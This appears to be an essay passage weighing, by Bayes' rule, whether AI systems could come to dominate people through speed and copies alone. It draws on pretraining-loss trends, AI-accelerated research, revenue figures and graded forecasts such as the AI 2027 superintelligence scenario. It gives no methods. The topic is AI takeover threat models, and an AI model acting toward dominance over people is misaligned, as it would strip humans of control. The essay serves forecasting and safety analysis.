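Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift someone's confidence. Take three claims about speed and copies. They bring dominance even without general competence, they bring it only with general competence, or they never bring it. Suppose someone starts out giving each claim equal weight and then observes $E$, that no AI system dominates people by December 2026. The new weight of claim $H_i$ is

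$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}.$$

The calculation uses the chance of seeing no dominance by now if each claim were true. If speed and copies alone were enough, four years of mass use should probably have produced some dominance, so 0.1 seems fair. If general competence is also necessary, the chance is perhaps 0.95. If speed and copies never bring dominance, the chance is 1.

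| Claim | Weight before | Chance of no dominance by now | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance even without general competence | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 5% |
| Dominance only with general competence | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 46% |
| Never | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 | 49% |

The evidence nearly rules out the claim that speed and copies are enough for dominance. The other two claims remain almost equally likely, because what happened was to be expected under both. It would take about 45 independent pieces of evidence this weak to move the odds between them from even to ten to one.

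These inputs are guesses, so the next table shows which of them matter. Its last three columns give the weights after accounting for the evidence.

| What changes | Even without competence | Only with competence | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Effects are slow, so 0.1 becomes 0.5 | 20% | 39% | 41% |
| Effects are very slow, so 0.1 becomes 0.9 | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| General competence may already be here, so 0.95 becomes 0.5 | 6% | 31% | 63% |
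| General competence has been here for a while, so 0.95 becomes 0.2 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| Starting weights of 80%, 10% and 10% | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Starting weights of 20%, 60% and 20% | 3% | 72% | 25% |

The most important input is the 0.95, and it combines both reasons for thinking it too early. Let $g$ be the chance that AI has already reached general competence, and $d$ the chance that dominance would have followed by now if it had. Then the chance of no dominance is

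$$1 - g \times d.$$

If $g$ is 10% and $d$ is 50%, the result is 0.95. Anyone who thinks today's models are already generally competent has to explain their lack of dominance by delay alone. With $g$ at 100%, $d$ must be as low as 5% to keep the result at 0.95, so that person must be nearly sure that competent systems would need more time than they have had.

Anyone who appeals to delay has to apply it to both claims. If power follows so slowly even from competent systems, it would presumably follow slowly from incompetent ones too. The 0.1 then has to rise as well, and the claim that speed and copies are enough becomes plausible again.

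The "never" in the third claim could also be true for several reasons. Owners might always keep control, or AI systems on opposite sides might always cancel each other out. The absence of dominance doesn't show which reason is correct.

Dominance as defined here doesn't have to kill anyone. Chimpanzees, for example, have lived under human dominance for a long time. This answers the objection that the absence of dominance could never count against the claim because dominance would kill everyone who might notice it.

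### How fast are the conditions changing?

The chance that general competence has arrived could rise quickly. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures on how well the company's models do at the basic task of predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare this measure and use it in shared safety standards. The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that really comes next at position $i$, its loss on $n$ tokens of unseen text is

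$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, where a lower loss means better prediction. Cotra and Denain, working with METR, fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, as in the formula, this means that the typical probability a model gives to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

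It's much less clear what this means for competence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models got far better at long tasks in that time, so most of the gain must have come from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this but accepts that it's possible because OpenAI used little text.

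gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, gw argues, so the drop in 2026 may reflect two years of ordinary research taking effect at once, along with computing power that the company hadn't been able to use well. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten again. Kaplan (2026) has since published a loss curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. If several companies' curves steepened at the same time, a problem at one company would be a poor explanation.

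The same dispute surrounds METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have multiplied researchers' labour if it caused the doubling. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to grow four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

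Cotra's naive extrapolation from there reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that faster research keeps producing AI that makes research faster still. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's finding by arguing that the record looks more like a single step for each company. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company's pace has doubled twice, so Anthropic may just have got the same improvement later.

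This is a serious objection to the extrapolation, but AI may still have caused Anthropic's step, as METR thought likely. A second doubling at either company, without a new training method to explain it, would be much stronger evidence of compounding. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and answered "Not yet".

Revenue is a better guide to whether people find the models useful. Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, adds together OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue. The total was \$2.1 billion at the start of 2024, \$6.5 billion a year later, \$30 billion at the start of 2026 and \$105 billion by August. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which inflates Anthropic's share. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports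 that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it was a year earlier, while Anthropic's growth had slowed.

You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because the models improve or because existing models spread to more users. If progress stopped, they expect revenue would keep rising for a while as more people adopted the existing ones. Electric motors had the same kind of delay, and the revenue figures probably partly reflect it. They also calculate, "very naively", that tripling every year would make AI revenue as large as the present world economy in about six years. AI revenue is still only \$105 billion, about a thousandth of the world economy.

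Spending on computing is rising too. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023. These sums reflect how much work AI does and how much people depend on it, not any power the models have.

### Forecasts that have come due

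Someone can use "too early" as an excuse in 2026, in 2036, and at any later date when machines still don't dominate. Like the threshold view, the claim needs a stated level of competence, but it also needs a date or a limit on the delay.

Some people have given dates. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Other forecasts have already failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions. It had settled five by August, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

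The results look very different for forecasters who gave numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares published forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Several come from a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. One is from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

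| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that models finish 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | \$90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |
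| Largest AI company's annual revenue rate | \$38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About \$65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Todd doesn't claim that every forecast was too low. His own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was \$225 billion, which now looks too high.

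Forecasters mostly underestimated what the models could do, but they correctly predicted that the wider economy would hardly change. A delay between competence and its effects would explain this. It would be explained equally well if the tests exaggerate how competent the models are at real work, and there is independent evidence that they do. But revenue also beat most forecasts, so the improvement isn't confined to tests.

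None of the forecasts in the table put AI dominance in 2026. Even *AI 2027* placed the step from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected the leading company to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of that year. Counting speed alone, that equals the labour of 50 million people, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for OpenAI's digital workers in October 2025. So the scenario's machines differ from today's mainly in competence, and someone who believed the scenario in April 2025 had no reason to expect dominance by now. This gives some support to the 0.95 in the calculation.

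In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's numerical predictions had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the step to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July they had raised the 65% figure to about 75%. Mowshowitz, in his November article on METR's findings, thought the speed-up at Anthropic was several months ahead of the original scenario.

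They also separate the arrival of competence from the delay after it. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, with about one more year to superintelligence. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with about two more years. Thomas Kwa of METR, using a simpler model listed in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. Full automation of coding isn't general competence, but people can recognise it when it happens, and a delay of one or two years is short enough to test.

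Suppose AI systems reach general competence in 2029 but still don't dominate anyone three years later. Someone who took those short delays seriously might give that outcome a 30% chance if competence were all that had been missing, and again a 10% chance if speed and copies were enough. The starting weights are 5% on the claim that speed and copies are enough, 46% on the claim that general competence brings dominance, and 49% on "never". Bayes' rule would then leave about 22% on the general competence claim and 77% on "never". If general competence still hasn't arrived by 2032, the 46% and 49% should barely move, and the forecasters will have been wrong about its timing.
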